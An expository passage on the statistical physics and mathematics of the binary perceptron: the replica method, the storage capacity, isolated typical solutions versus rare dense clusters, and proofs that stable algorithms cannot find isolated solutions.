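Both statements can be true because a few datasets have enormous numbers of solutions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical dataset has e^(0.2N) solutions, but a fraction e^(−0.1N) of datasets have e^(0.5N) each. The rare datasets then contribute e^(0.4N) to the average, exponentially more than the typical ones. When N is large, someone drawing datasets at random would almost never draw a rare one, and so would almost always find far fewer solutions than the average.

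In the perceptron, the datasets with unusually many solutions are those whose patterns lean in a common direction, because a weight setting that points the same way satisfies most of them easily. Averaging Z favours these datasets because it counts each dataset in proportion to its number of solutions. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, point out that one can recognise the favoured datasets by adding up their patterns and measuring the length of the sum. For patterns with Gaussian entries and α = 0.5, the squared length in these datasets is about 32% above its usual value. When N is 1000, fewer than one random dataset in a billion has an excess that large.

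Taking logarithms first removes the problem. Consider a product of 100 random factors, each equally likely to be 2 or 8. Its average is 5^100, because each factor averages 5. But about half the factors in any one product will be 2 and half will be 8, so the product is usually somewhere near 4^100, which is five billion times smaller. The average of the logarithm gives the right answer, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms stays relatively close to its average. Each new pattern multiplies Z by a random factor in much the same way. Physicists therefore average the entropy density over datasets,

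φ = (1/N) × E[ln Z], in the limit of large N,

and expect a typical dataset to have about e^(Nφ) solutions. They call this the quenched average, and they call the logarithm of E[Z] the annealed average. The annealed average is never smaller than the quenched one, so φ is at most (1 − α) ln 2.

### Gardner's programme and the replica trick

Physicists first asked how many patterns a network can store with a particular learning rule. Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, stores about 0.14 patterns per neuron, and a version that keeps only the sign of each weight stores about 0.1. In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner instead considered all possible weight settings and calculated what share of them stores the patterns. The number of patterns per neuron at which this share falls to zero is the capacity of the best possible rule. She found a capacity of 2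 for continuous weights. Krauth and Mézard carried out the calculation for weights of ±1 in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (1989).

The difficulty is that E[ln Z] has a logarithm inside the average. The replica trick gets around it with the identity

E[ln Z] = limit, as n goes to 0, of (1/n) × ln E[Z^n],

which holds because Z^n is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. If Z is 2 or 8 with equal probability, for example, the right-hand side is 1.609 at n = 1, 1.410 at n = 0.1 and 1.389 at n = 0.01. It approaches ln 4 = 1.386, the average of the logarithm.

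Nobody can calculate E[Z^n] directly for a small fractional n, but for whole numbers it is manageable. The calculation has four steps.

1. Make copies. For a whole number n, Z^n is the number of ordered lists of n solutions to the same dataset, with repeats allowed. Physicists call the n members of a list replicas. E[Z^n] is then a sum over all lists of n weight settings, in which each list contributes the probability that all its members satisfy all the patterns.
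2. Replace the patterns with overlaps. Since the patterns are independent, each probability is the M-th power of the probability for a single pattern. The n copies produce n weighted sums for that pattern, and for large N these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Their correlations are the overlaps between copies, q_ab = (1/N) × (the sum over i of w_i^a × w_i^b). Two copies that differ in a fraction d of their weights have overlap 1 − 2d. The probability depends on the copies only through these overlaps.
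3. Find the overlaps that matter. The number of lists with given overlaps grows exponentially with N, while the probability that they satisfy all the patterns shrinks exponentially. One set of overlaps gives the best trade-off and supplies nearly the whole sum, so the sum over an astronomical number of lists becomes a maximisation over a few numbers.
4. Guess the structure and let n go to 0. The copies are interchangeable, so the natural guess is that every pair has the same overlap q. Physicists call this guess replica symmetry. It turns the result into a formula in which n can take any value, including values close to 0.

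The case n = 2 shows how overlaps affect E[Zⁿ]. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) gives the formula for this case. Two settings with overlap q both satisfy a random pattern with probability 1/2 − arccos(q)/(2π), which is 1/4 at q = 0 and 1/2 at q = 1. Most pairs of settings have an overlap near 0, but pairs with a higher overlap are more likely to both satisfy every pattern. At α = 0.5, the pairs that contribute most to E[Z²] balance these two effects at q ≈ 0.27. E[Z²] then exceeds the square of E[Z] by a factor of about e^(0.043N), or more than 10^18 when N is 1000. If most datasets had close to the average number of solutions, and none had vastly more, E[Z²] would be about equal to the square of E[Z].

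The limit n → 0 gives the formula for the entropy density:

φ = −q̂(1 − q)/2 + ⟨ln(2 cosh(x√q̂))⟩ + α⟨ln H(x√(q/(1 − q)))⟩.

The angle brackets mean an average over x drawn from a standard Gaussian, and H(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The auxiliary variable q̂ enforces the chosen overlap, and one picks q and q̂ so that small changes in either leave φ unchanged. The last term comes from the patterns and lowers φ. With no patterns, both variables are 0 and φ = ln 2, which corresponds to all 2^N settings. Keeping both at 0 when there are patterns would give the naive (1 − α) ln 2. But q is positive for every α above 0, and it equals the typical overlap between two solutions drawn at random.

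This calculation is not a proof. The values of E[Z^n] at positive integers n don't by themselves determine its behaviour near n = 0. The calculation also takes the limits of large N and small n in the wrong order, as Zecchina and Perrupato note in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026). Replica symmetry can also be wrong. It fails at low temperature in the best-known model of spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which physicists invented the method. Giorgio Parisi worked out a more elaborate structure to replace it.

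### A capacity of 0.833

According to the formula, φ falls steadily as α grows. An earlier replica calculation by Gardner and Bernard Derrida gave a candidate capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, the value of α at which q reaches 1 and all the solutions have merged into one. This criterion gives the right capacity for continuous weights, but it can't be right for binary weights because 4/π exceeds the limit of 1. At that value φ is also negative, which would mean less than one solution.

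Krauth and Mézard instead took the capacity to be the point where φ reaches zero, at α ≈ 0.833. To check replica symmetry, they let the copies fall into groups, with a higher overlap within groups than between them. They found no solution of this kind below 0.833. Above it they found one in which the overlap within a group was exactly 1, so each group had shrunk to a single setting. At 0.833, where the binary perceptron's solutions vanish, two typical solutions have an overlap of only about 0.56, which means they still differ in about 22% of their weights.

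Krauth and Mézard also gave a rougher argument, which starts from Gardner's result for continuous weights. The binary settings are the corners of a cube inscribed in a sphere, and the points on the sphere that satisfy every pattern form a region. If that region covers a fraction f of the sphere and is oriented at random, it contains 2^N × f corners on average. This number drops below 1 at α ≈ 0.85. The argument still uses an average, but only over orientations, so datasets with an unusually large region no longer inflate it. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) uses this argument to prove rigorously that the capacity is below 0.847. The best published upper bound before that was 0.9963, proved by Kim and Roche in 1998.

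*Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proves that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Brice Huang, 2024) proves a matching upper bound. Both proofs had to deal with the datasets that distort the average E[Z]. Huang attributes the distortion to variation between datasets in the barycentre, the average position of all the solutions. Datasets whose barycentre lies in an exceptional place dominate E[Z].

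Ding and Sun therefore ran an iterative algorithm that approximates the barycentre and averaged only over datasets on which the algorithm behaves the same way. They could ignore solutions that were hard to count when proving a lower bound, but an upper bound has to include every solution, which made the same calculation intractable. Huang replaced that calculation with a simpler one by showing that real datasets are close enough to artificial ones built around a chosen barycentre.

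Each proof assumed that an explicit function has its maximum at the point indicated by numerical plots. Gong and Li cite a 2026 paper in which Shmalo verified the remaining numerical conditions, and they regard the capacity as established.

### Counting the neighbours of a typical solution

The entropy density and the typical overlap don't determine how many other solutions lie near a given one. Suppose there are e^(0.1N) solutions, grouped into clumps of e^(0.01N) close neighbours. Two solutions drawn at random would almost never come from the same clump, so the Hamming distance between them (the number of weights in which they differ) would typically be large, even though every solution had a great many neighbours. Ruling this out requires counting the solutions near a given one.

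Huang and colleagues counted pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction d of their weights. At d = 0 each solution pairs only with itself, so there are as many pairs as solutions. If there are exponentially fewer pairs than solutions at some small d, most solutions have no partner at that distance. The replica calculation gave this result for every positive α, because the number of pairs drops steeply as d moves away from 0. They found that their predicted counts agreed well with estimates for individual random datasets with 501 weights. The estimates came from message passing, an iterative method that relies on similar approximations, so the check was only partly independent.

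Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, approached the question more directly. They imagined drawing one solution w uniformly from all Z of them and counting the other solutions at distance dN from it. Calling that count 𝒩(w, d), they calculated

V(d) = (1/N) × E[(1/Z) × (the sum over all solutions w of ln 𝒩(w, d))].

Physicists call this quantity the Franz–Parisi potential. The inner logarithm keeps a few solutions with huge numbers of neighbours from dominating, so V describes the surroundings of a typical solution. Evaluating the formula requires two sets of replicas, one for the factor 1/Z, which is the limit of Z^(n−1) as n goes to 0, and one for the logarithm.

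V is largest at the typical distance between solutions, where it equals φ, because nearly all solutions lie at that distance from the chosen one. As d shrinks, V falls, and below some minimum distance it is negative. The typical number of solutions there is less than one, so there are none. This minimum distance grows with α. It can be very small: Huang and colleagues had put it at about a thousandth of the weights or less for α below 0.5. But it is a fixed fraction of N, so in a large network, getting from a typical solution to any other requires changing many weights at once. Zecchina and Perrupato compare the resulting landscape to a golf course with holes far apart.

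Krauth and Mézard's results had already suggested that solutions lie in tiny clusters, but such a cluster could still have contained a few close neighbours. According to Huang and Kabashima, a typical solution has no close neighbours. Their calculation assumed replica symmetry. At small α the dip in V was too slight to see numerically, so they relied on the slope of V at d = 0, which they found to be negative and infinite for every α above 0.

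### Why a small change breaks a solution

A short estimate explains the steep slope. If we reverse k of a solution's N weights, the weighted sum for each pattern changes from U + V to U − V, where U comes from the N − k unchanged weights and V is the original contribution of the k reversed ones. For Gaussian patterns, U is typically of size √N and V of size √k. The sum can change sign only if |U| < |V|, so U has to fall in a window about √k wide, although it is spread over a range of about √N. The probability of a sign change is therefore of order √(k/N), and for small k/N it is close to (2/π)√(k/N).

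Suppose N is a million and α is 0.5, so there are 500,000 patterns. The weighted sums are typically about 1000 in size, but there are so many patterns that about 800 of the sums lie between 0 and 2. The solution only just satisfies the patterns with these small sums, and in general the number of such patterns is of order √N. Reversing a single weight moves each sum up or down by about 2. The new setting is a solution only if none of these 800 or so sums becomes negative.

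All M patterns survive a change of k weights with probability

(1 − (2/π)√(k/N))^M ≈ e^(−(2α/π)√(Nk)).

We weigh this against the number of ways to choose the k weights, which is at most (eN/k)^k. The table compares the two for N = 1,000,000 and α = 0.5.

| Weights reversed (k) | Ways to choose them | Chance that one choice gives a solution | Average number of solutions at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
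| 1 | 10^6 | 10^−138 | 10^−132 |
| 100 | 10^442 | 10^−1387 | 10^−945 |
| 1000 | 10^3432 | 10^−4417 | 10^−985 |
| 10,000 | 10^24,319 | 10^−14,308 | 10^10,010 |

The average number of other solutions goes from tiny to huge near k = 2000, or 0.2% of the weights. Below that, the average is so small that almost certainly no other solutions exist. The huge average in the last row may come from rare datasets, so it doesn't show that there are solutions at that distance. E[Z] didn't give the right capacity for the same reason.

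Lowering α shrinks the region around a typical solution that contains no other solutions, but never removes it. The number of ways to choose which k weights to reverse adds about k ln(N/k) to the exponent, and the patterns subtract a multiple of α√(Nk). The ratio of the first term to the second is proportional to √(k/N) × ln(N/k)/α, which goes to zero as k/N does. So for any positive α, the second term is larger at short enough distances. This happens because the loss grows as √k. If it were proportional to k, as it would be if each reversed weight broke a fixed number of patterns on its own, the first term would be larger at short distances.

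In many other problems with random constraints, typical solutions are not isolated. In random satisfiability problems, each constraint involves only a few variables, and some variables appear in no constraint. Those can take any value, so every solution has exponentially many others around it. In the perceptron, by contrast, every pattern involves every weight, and a large network always has some patterns that are close to failing.

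### The proof of strong freezing

The estimate has a gap because it starts from a fixed weight setting and then uses random patterns that this setting satisfies. In the original model, the dataset comes first, and a solution is then drawn from those that satisfy it. Mathematicians call the estimate's version the planted model, and physicists use it to study a perceptron that learns from a teacher, with the planted setting as the teacher. A planted dataset has at least one solution at any α, and Lucibello and Malatesta give α ≈ 1.245 as the point beyond which the teacher is the only one.

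The planted model produces each dataset with probability proportional to its number of solutions, so it over-represents the rare datasets that inflate E[Z]. A property that almost always holds in the planted model could therefore fail for almost all ordinary datasets.

Mathematicians first closed this gap for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each weighted sum must lie between −κ√N and κ√N for some fixed κ. Whenever w is a solution, −w is too, so the barycentre is always at zero. Z then stays close enough to its average for results to carry over from the planted model. Perkins and Xu proved strong freezing for the symmetric version by adding the patterns one at a time and tracking how far ln Z can drift from ln E[Z]. Abbe, Li and Sly proved it by working out the limiting distribution of Z/E[Z].

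Neither method works for the original perceptron, where Z is expected to be exponentially smaller than its average at every α. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, spring 2026) still described strong freezing there only as "widely believed".

Gong and Li proved in October 2026 that typical solutions are isolated. For every α above 0 and large enough N, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within distance δN. This holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), where δ and c are positive constants that depend on α and on the distribution of the pattern entries. The entries can have any distribution, as long as they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem also covers the symmetric version, and its proof doesn't use the capacity.

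The proof bounds the fraction of solutions that have a close neighbour without comparing Z with its average. This fraction is at most the number of ordered pairs of close solutions divided by Z, so for two given settings σ and τ, the proof must bound the average of 1/Z over the datasets that both settings solve. This is hard because whether σ and τ are solutions is correlated with Z, the number of solutions.

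Gong and Li make the number of patterns random, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean M. We can sort the patterns by the set of weight settings each one allows. Because the total is Poisson, the numbers of patterns of each sort are independent. If σ is a solution, every pattern present allows σ. Adding another such pattern can only remove other solutions, so it can only lower the chance that τ is a solution and can only raise 1/Z. By the FKG inequality, a classical result, two quantities that respond in opposite directions to the same independent variables can't be positively correlated. The average of their product is then at most the product of their averages, so we can bound the chance that τ survives separately from 1/Z.

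For each σ, the remaining Z-dependent factor is the average of 1/Z over datasets, with datasets that σ doesn't solve counted as 0. Summed over all σ, these averages come to at most 1, because a dataset with Z solutions contributes 1/Z exactly Z times, so Z drops out of the calculation. Going back to exactly M patterns multiplies the bound by at most 3√M, which is negligible beside the exponentials. The final bound has the same form as the estimate above, but with an exponent half as large, and the only effect is a smaller δ. Gong and Li report that the idea of combining a Poisson total with the FKG inequality came from GPT-6, an OpenAI language model.

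The fraction of exceptions, e^(−c√N), is much larger than the e^(−cN) one might expect, because of the nearest neighbours. To be a solution too, a setting at distance 1 from a solution only has to satisfy the roughly √N patterns that the original barely satisfies, so a solution has such a neighbour with probability about e^(−c√N). Exceptions are far rarer at distances proportional to N. For any θ between 0 and δ, the fraction of solutions that have another solution at a distance between θN and δN is exponentially small in N. A solution drawn uniformly from those of a large binary perceptron would therefore almost certainly be isolated. Solutions with exponentially many others within distance δN may still exist, but they can make up only an exponentially small share.

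## Rare dense clusters of solutions

Simple algorithms can train large binary perceptrons, which is surprising if typical solutions are isolated. A search that changes a few weights at a time cannot detect that an isolated solution is near, and physicists expected such searches to get stuck. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list four algorithms that fit random labels in a time almost proportional to N. They work up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75 patterns per weight, not far below the capacity of 0.833.

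Baldassi and colleagues explored the surroundings of the solutions that these algorithms returned. Starting from one such solution, they moved at random from solution to solution, reversing one weight at a time. A typical solution almost certainly has no other solution one reversal away, so a walk from it couldn't begin. These walks continued until a fixed fraction of the weights had changed, and the estimated number of solutions at a given distance grew exponentially with N. A separate estimate by message passing, with 10,001 weights and 0.4 patterns per weight, also found more neighbours than the theory predicts for a typical solution. The theory was right about typical solutions, but the algorithms were returning atypical ones.

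### Weighting each solution by its neighbours

Let 𝒩(w, d) again be the number of solutions that differ from the solution w in a fraction d of the weights. Its logarithm divided by N is the local entropy of w at distance d. The Franz–Parisi potential averages the local entropy over all solutions and counts each of them once. Baldassi and colleagues instead gave each solution the weight 𝒩(w, d)^y, which is the exponential of y times N times its local entropy, and calculated

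Φ(y) = (1/N) × E[ln(the sum over all solutions w of 𝒩(w, d)^y)].

The larger y is, the more weight the sum gives to solutions with many neighbours. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are three classes of solutions, and we count neighbours at one fixed distance.

| Class | Solutions in the class | Neighbours of each | Total weight | Dominates when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e^(0.30N) | e^(0.01N) | e^((0.30 + 0.01y)N) | y < 2.5 |
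| B | e^(0.20N) | e^(0.05N) | e^((0.20 + 0.05y)N) | 2.5 < y < 6 |
| C | e^(0.02N) | e^(0.08N) | e^((0.02 + 0.08y)N) | y > 6 |

The ordinary count corresponds to y = 0. When N is 1000, class A then outnumbers class C by a factor of e^280, or about 10^121. The average over all solutions is therefore effectively the average over class A, and class C would affect it only after more than a hundred decimal places. A more accurate calculation wouldn't help, because even an exact average would give practically no information about class C. Counting pairs of neighbouring solutions, as Huang and colleagues had done in 2013, corresponds to y = 1, which in the example is still too small to reveal class B or C.

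In the real problem, local entropy varies continuously. If Σ(s) is the entropy density of the solutions whose local entropy is s, then

Φ(y) = the maximum over s of [Σ(s) + y × s].

Φ determines both quantities. Its slope at y is the local entropy s of the solutions that dominate the sum, and Φ minus y times the slope is Σ(s), which measures how many such solutions there are. As y rises, the dominant solutions become fewer and have more neighbours. Baldassi and colleagues raised y until Σ reached zero, the lowest value it can have if any solutions are left, and read off the local entropy of the few that remained. They repeated this for each distance and density.

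They calculated Φ with the replica method, using one set of copies for the reference solutions and another for their neighbours. They assumed replica symmetry, which left nine coupled equations to solve numerically.

### A break near 0.77

With no patterns, every weight setting is a solution, so the local entropy at distance d is −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). This is the maximum for any dataset. At d = 0.01 it is 0.056, which corresponds to about e^56 settings when N is 1000.

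For every density α below capacity, Baldassi and colleagues found reference solutions with positive local entropy at all small enough distances d. Near d = 0, the local entropy curves for different densities nearly coincide with the ceiling. The dense region around a reference solution shrinks as α grows and disappears at capacity. At large distances, the local entropy equals the ordinary entropy density φ, because typical solutions dominate the count again.

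Up to α = 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it levels off. At 0.78 part of the curve slopes downwards, and at 0.79 the curve has a gap and some negative values. The downward slope is already a sign of an error. Where it begins and ends, the neighbours of a reference solution are as close to one another as they are to the reference, so any of them could also serve as a reference. There are exponentially many neighbours, but the calculation set Σ to zero, which allows only a few references. The assumption of replica symmetry must therefore be wrong in that range.

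Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the failure marks a real change in the solutions. Below 0.77, the densest regions would belong to one huge connected structure, and above it this structure would break into separate pieces that are hard to find. Zecchina and Perrupato still presented this as a conjecture in 2026. The conjecture fits the fact that the best algorithms stopped working at around 0.75.

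The figure has held up under a method that doesn't use replicas. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, calculated the local entropy with fully lifted random duality theory. At the second level of approximation, his numerical results closely match the replica curves, and the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. He puts the limit of existing algorithms at about 0.75 to 0.77. Baldassi and colleagues had also checked a slightly simpler version of their problem with a more elaborate replica structure, and the results barely changed. The figure is therefore well supported, but nobody has proved it or shown that the dense regions separate there.

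### Predicting a teacher

To study generalisation, Baldassi and colleagues replaced the random labels with labels from a second binary perceptron, the teacher. A solution whose overlap with the teacher is R misclassifies a fraction arccos(R)/π of new inputs, which is 50% at R = 0 and 33% at R = 0.5.

The solutions are arranged much as before. Typical ones are isolated at every density, and the local entropy of the best reference solutions rises steadily up to about 1.1 patterns per weight. These reference solutions make fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions. Their predicted error rate closely matches the rate measured for solutions found by one of the simple algorithms, using 100 random datasets per density and 10,001 weights.

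Baldassi and colleagues show the size of the improvement only as curves, but two error rates that are easier to calculate put a limit on it. At α = 0.5, the replica equations give a typical solution an overlap of about 0.29 with the teacher, which means an error rate of 40%. A majority vote over all the solutions, which is the best possible use of the data, has an error rate of 32%. At α = 1, the two rates are 31% and 23%. The curve for dense regions lies between the two, so at these values of α a solution from a dense region has an error rate at most eight or nine percentage points lower than that of a typical solution.

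The teacher's weights are random, so once the data are fixed, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher. The expected overlap between the teacher and a solution picked using only the data is therefore that solution's average overlap with all the solutions. Solutions from dense regions predict better because they are closer, on average, to the rest, which also puts them nearer the barycentre.

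The teacher is almost certainly a typical solution, isolated like the others. An algorithm that ends up in a dense region has therefore found a different rule from the one that produced the labels, but one that agrees with the teacher more often than a randomly drawn solution would.

Baldassi and colleagues saw a similar pattern on images of handwritten digits. They extended one of the algorithms to networks with several layers of binary weights. The smallest network that fitted the whole training set misclassified about 2.4% of the test images, and a larger one misclassified 1.25%. As they moved away from the small network's solution through other solutions, the test error rose and the density of surrounding solutions fell.

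### Room for error

Solutions in dense regions also withstand changes to their weights. The margin is one measure of this robustness. A solution to the original perceptron has margin κ if every weighted sum is at least κ√N, whereas an ordinary solution only needs every sum to be positive.

With a million weights and 500,000 patterns, as before, a solution with margin 0.1 has every sum at least 100. Reversing 50 randomly chosen weights changes each sum by about 14. A pattern fails only if its sum drops by at least 100, about seven times the typical change, so the chance that any of the 500,000 patterns fails is less than one in a million. A typical solution has only about a 10^−138 chance of still satisfying every pattern after one weight is reversed.

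Zecchina and Perrupato describe replica results in which high-margin solutions are rarer than typical ones and closer to each other. Solutions with progressively lower margins usually surround each high-margin solution, and the dense regions that algorithms reach form where many of these groups merge. A high margin also protects against noise in the inputs. This may help with generalisation, because a new input that resembles a training pattern is then likely to get the same label.

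Abbe, Li and Sly proved part of this picture in *Binary perceptron* (2021). They showed that almost all solutions with a margin above the required one lie in clusters whose diameter is at least a fixed fraction of N. A cluster is a largest possible set of solutions in which any member can be reached from any other by changing one weight at a time without leaving the set. Its diameter is the greatest number of weights in which two members differ.

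In the symmetric binary perceptron, κ limits the size of every sum, so a smaller κ is stricter. With 1000 weights and 500 patterns, about 2 × 10^−17 of the solutions at κ = 1 would still qualify at κ = 0.9. In a large network, nearly all of these are isolated from each other at κ = 0.9, because they are the typical solutions of that problem. At κ = 1, nearly all of them lie in large clusters. Whether they count as typical or rare therefore depends on which problem's solutions we draw from.

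For the symmetric model, the theorem implies that a cluster of this size exists at every density below capacity. To prove the same for the original perceptron, Abbe and colleagues had to assume that its capacity changes continuously with the required margin, so that solutions with a little margin to spare exist right up to capacity. The existence of a large cluster is not enough to make the problem easy, because no known efficient algorithm works close to capacity.

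### A cluster that spans the space

Abbe and colleagues proved a much stronger result for low densities. If α is small enough, the symmetric model has a cluster of diameter N, the largest possible. This cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight, and one can be turned into the other by reversing one weight at a time, with a solution at every step. In the original perceptron, two solutions can't be complete opposites, so the theorem instead gives a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)N for any ε > 0, though a smaller ε may require a smaller α.

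The proof uses an algorithm that sets most of the weights arbitrarily and then chooses the rest to correct the patterns that would otherwise fail. Changing the arbitrary weights one at a time, and rerunning the correction after each change, produces a family of solutions. Abbe and colleagues show how to fill the gaps between these with further solutions. The algorithm is efficient, so the proof gives a way to find a member of the cluster as well as showing that the cluster exists.

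The theorem covers much lower densities than the experiments do. For the original perceptron with no required margin, Abbe and colleagues set the constant in their algorithm to one pattern per 10,000 weights, whereas simple algorithms still work at 0.7 patterns per weight. Abbe and colleagues leave open up to what density such a cluster survives, whether there is only one, and whether it disappears at the density where efficient algorithms start to fail.

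They showed that the cluster holds an exponentially small share of the solutions in the symmetric model, and they believed that the same was true in the original one. This now follows from a 2026 theorem by Gong and Li, who proved that only an exponentially small fraction of solutions have another solution at a distance between θN and δN. Every member of a cluster has one, because some other member is at least half the cluster's diameter away, and the path to it passes through solutions at every smaller distance from the starting member.

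### Counting around a high-margin solution

A cluster with a large diameter could still be thin, like a long thread. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, counted how many solutions surround one with margin to spare. They drew a reference solution from those that satisfy a stricter threshold κ0, and counted the solutions at threshold κ that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights. When α is small, the local entropy is

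−d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d) + α × (the average of ln p),

where p is the probability that a setting at distance d still satisfies a given pattern, and the average runs over the sums that the reference solution can have. The first two terms count the settings at that distance, and the last accounts for those that break a pattern. Their proof of the formula assumes that the entropy varies little from one dataset to the next.

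Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues then solved the resulting equations numerically, using the strictest κ0 that still has solutions. Two thresholds emerged, both proportional to √(α/ln(1/α)):

- Above 1.429 times this quantity, the number of solutions grows steadily with distance from the reference.
- Below 1.429 times, the number rises to a peak near the reference, falls, and then rises again.
- Below 1.239 times, there is a range of distances with no solutions at all, so the region around the reference is cut off from the rest.

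At α = 0.01, these formulas give the two thresholds as κ ≈ 0.067 and κ ≈ 0.058. Solutions exist for κ down to about 10^−30, so for nearly all κ between that value and 0.058, the dense region around such a reference is isolated.

The same work cleared up a doubt about the replica method. Physicists' standard way of counting rare clusters had not found dense ones in the binary perceptron. Using a replica calculation, Barbier and colleagues found that the standard equations do describe such clusters in the symmetric model, but only if one parameter is much larger than 1. Nobody had looked there because the parameter always lies between 0 and 1 for typical solutions.

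### From dense to connected

High local entropy means a solution has many others near it, but is weak evidence about whether a search could move among them. In *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Barbier (2024) calculated the surroundings of a solution whose sums follow any chosen distribution within the allowed range. If the distribution doesn't fall to zero at the edge of the range, the solution has no others at short distances because, as with typical solutions, too many patterns only just pass.

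This undermines a simple reading of the local-entropy results. Weighting by 𝒩(w, d)^y selects reference solutions with many neighbours, but it doesn't weight the neighbours in the same way, so most of them can be isolated. Barbier therefore studied chains in which each solution is very close to the one before. In the simplest chains, each solution depends only on its predecessor. At α = 0.5, these chains can lose all resemblance to their starting point only if κ exceeds about √(0.91 ln N). For a million weights this threshold is about 3.5, which is so lenient that a random weight setting fails only about 200 of the 500,000 patterns. At smaller κ, other chains can still get as far from their starting point, but each of their solutions depends on more of the chain's history.

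Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, changed the weighting instead. He favoured solutions with many neighbours, whose neighbours also have many neighbours, and so on, while letting the distance between successive solutions shrink to zero. According to his replica calculation, the resulting cluster is star-shaped and spans the whole parameter space. The most robust solutions form its core, while most of its solutions lie at the edge and are less robust. Paths through the core connect the edge solutions to each other.

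Even the solutions at the edge of this star have few sums near the limit. Their sums follow a bell curve multiplied by a factor close to 1 − (u/κ)², where u is the sum divided by √N. This factor falls to zero at the limit, u = ±κ. Reversing k weights puts at risk the sums within about √k of the limit. Because the density of sums there is proportional to their distance from the limit, the number of patterns at risk is proportional to k, rather than to √(Nk) as for a typical solution. At short distances, the number of ways to choose the k weights outweighs a loss proportional to k, so these solutions do have close neighbours.

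Barbier tested the prediction with a search that used this factor to steer away from sums near the limit. The search started from a large threshold κ and lowered it in steps of 0.005. At each step, it changed the weights until they bore almost no resemblance to those at the start of the step. It kept finding solutions until κ was close to the value where, by his calculation, paths through the core become unstable.

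His calculation still assumes that each solution in a chain is directly correlated only with its neighbors. He showed that chains of this kind are never the most numerous, so they account for at most a minority of the connected solutions. Clusters of other shapes may still exist at stricter thresholds.

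## Why efficient algorithms reach rare solutions

A search algorithm's output depends on the patterns it reads and perhaps on some random numbers. For many algorithms, a small change in the patterns changes the output only slightly. But a small change in the patterns destroys an isolated solution, and the nearest replacement is usually far away. In 2026 mathematicians used this mismatch to prove that a broad class of algorithms, when they succeed reliably, find only rare solutions of the binary perceptron.

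### What a small change in the data does

Take a typical solution of a perceptron with a million weights and 500,000 patterns, and let every pattern entry change by about 1%. If G is the table of all the entries, drawn from a standard Gaussian, the new table is

G̃ = √(1 − η) × G + √η × G′,

where G′ is a fresh, independent table and η = 0.0001. The factor √(1 − η) keeps the variance of the entries at 1, so G̃ is as ordinary a dataset as G.

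The change shifts each weighted sum by a random amount of about 10. Most sums are around 1000 in size, so most patterns do not fail. But a typical solution has about 4000 sums between 0 and 10, and around 1600 patterns fail after the change. The probability that none fails is below 10^−800. In a solution with margin 0.1, all sums are at least 100, so almost certainly no pattern would fail.

*Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) shows that in the symmetric model, where every sum has to stay between two limits, almost every solution to the old data is far from any solution to the new data. The nearest one differs in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. With Gaussian patterns, a relative change of order (ln N)/N in each entry is enough to cause this. An algorithm that returned the old solution must therefore either return a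 very different one for the new data or fail.

### Two theorems about stable algorithms

An algorithm is stable if its output changes little when the data change slightly. Gong and colleagues make this precise using the same perturbation, with η shrinking to zero as N grows, but more slowly than (ln N)/N. They run the algorithm on G and G̃ with the same random numbers and call it stable if, with probability tending to 1, the distance between the two outputs is negligible compared with √N. For outputs made of ±1 weights, this means that the fraction of weights that differ tends to zero.

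Fix a fraction ι between 0 and 1, and call a solution isolated if no other solution lies within ιN weights of it. An algorithm locates a solution if its output, which may include fractional weights, comes within a distance of √(ιN)/3. Gong and colleagues proved two theorems for the original perceptron with Gaussian patterns, at every density and every required margin:

- P(a stable algorithm locates an isolated solution) ≤ (3√17 − 9)/4 + o(1) ≈ 0.842, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as N grows.
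- If a stable algorithm locates a solution with probability 1 − o(1), it locates an isolated one with probability only o(1).

The proof of the 0.842 bound assumes that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability p, then shows that a large p leads to a contradiction.

1. Run the algorithm on G and draw a small ball around its output. The ball is so small that any two settings inside it differ in fewer than ιN weights.
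2. Run the algorithm again on G̃. By stability, the new output is close to the old one, so if this run also succeeds, the isolated solution it locates is in the ball. No other solution can be there. The ball therefore contains exactly one solution to G̃ with some probability S, which is at least about p.
3. No single setting accounts for much more than half of these cases. The old isolated solution must satisfy some pattern only barely, since otherwise one could reverse a weight without breaking anything, and the noise breaks that pattern about half the time. Every other setting in the ball failed some pattern in G, and the noise repairs this at most about half the time.
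4. It is therefore possible to divide the settings in the ball into two groups that each contribute at least a third of S. The product of the two contributions is at least (1/3)(2/3)S² = 2S²/9.
5. All these settings are nearly the same, so noise that helps one tends to help the others. By Pitt's inequality, a classical result about positively correlated Gaussian variables, the probability that both groups contain a solution is at least the product of the separate probabilities, and so at least 2S²/9. But in that case the ball contains two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 − S.

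So 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, which fails once S exceeds 0.842.

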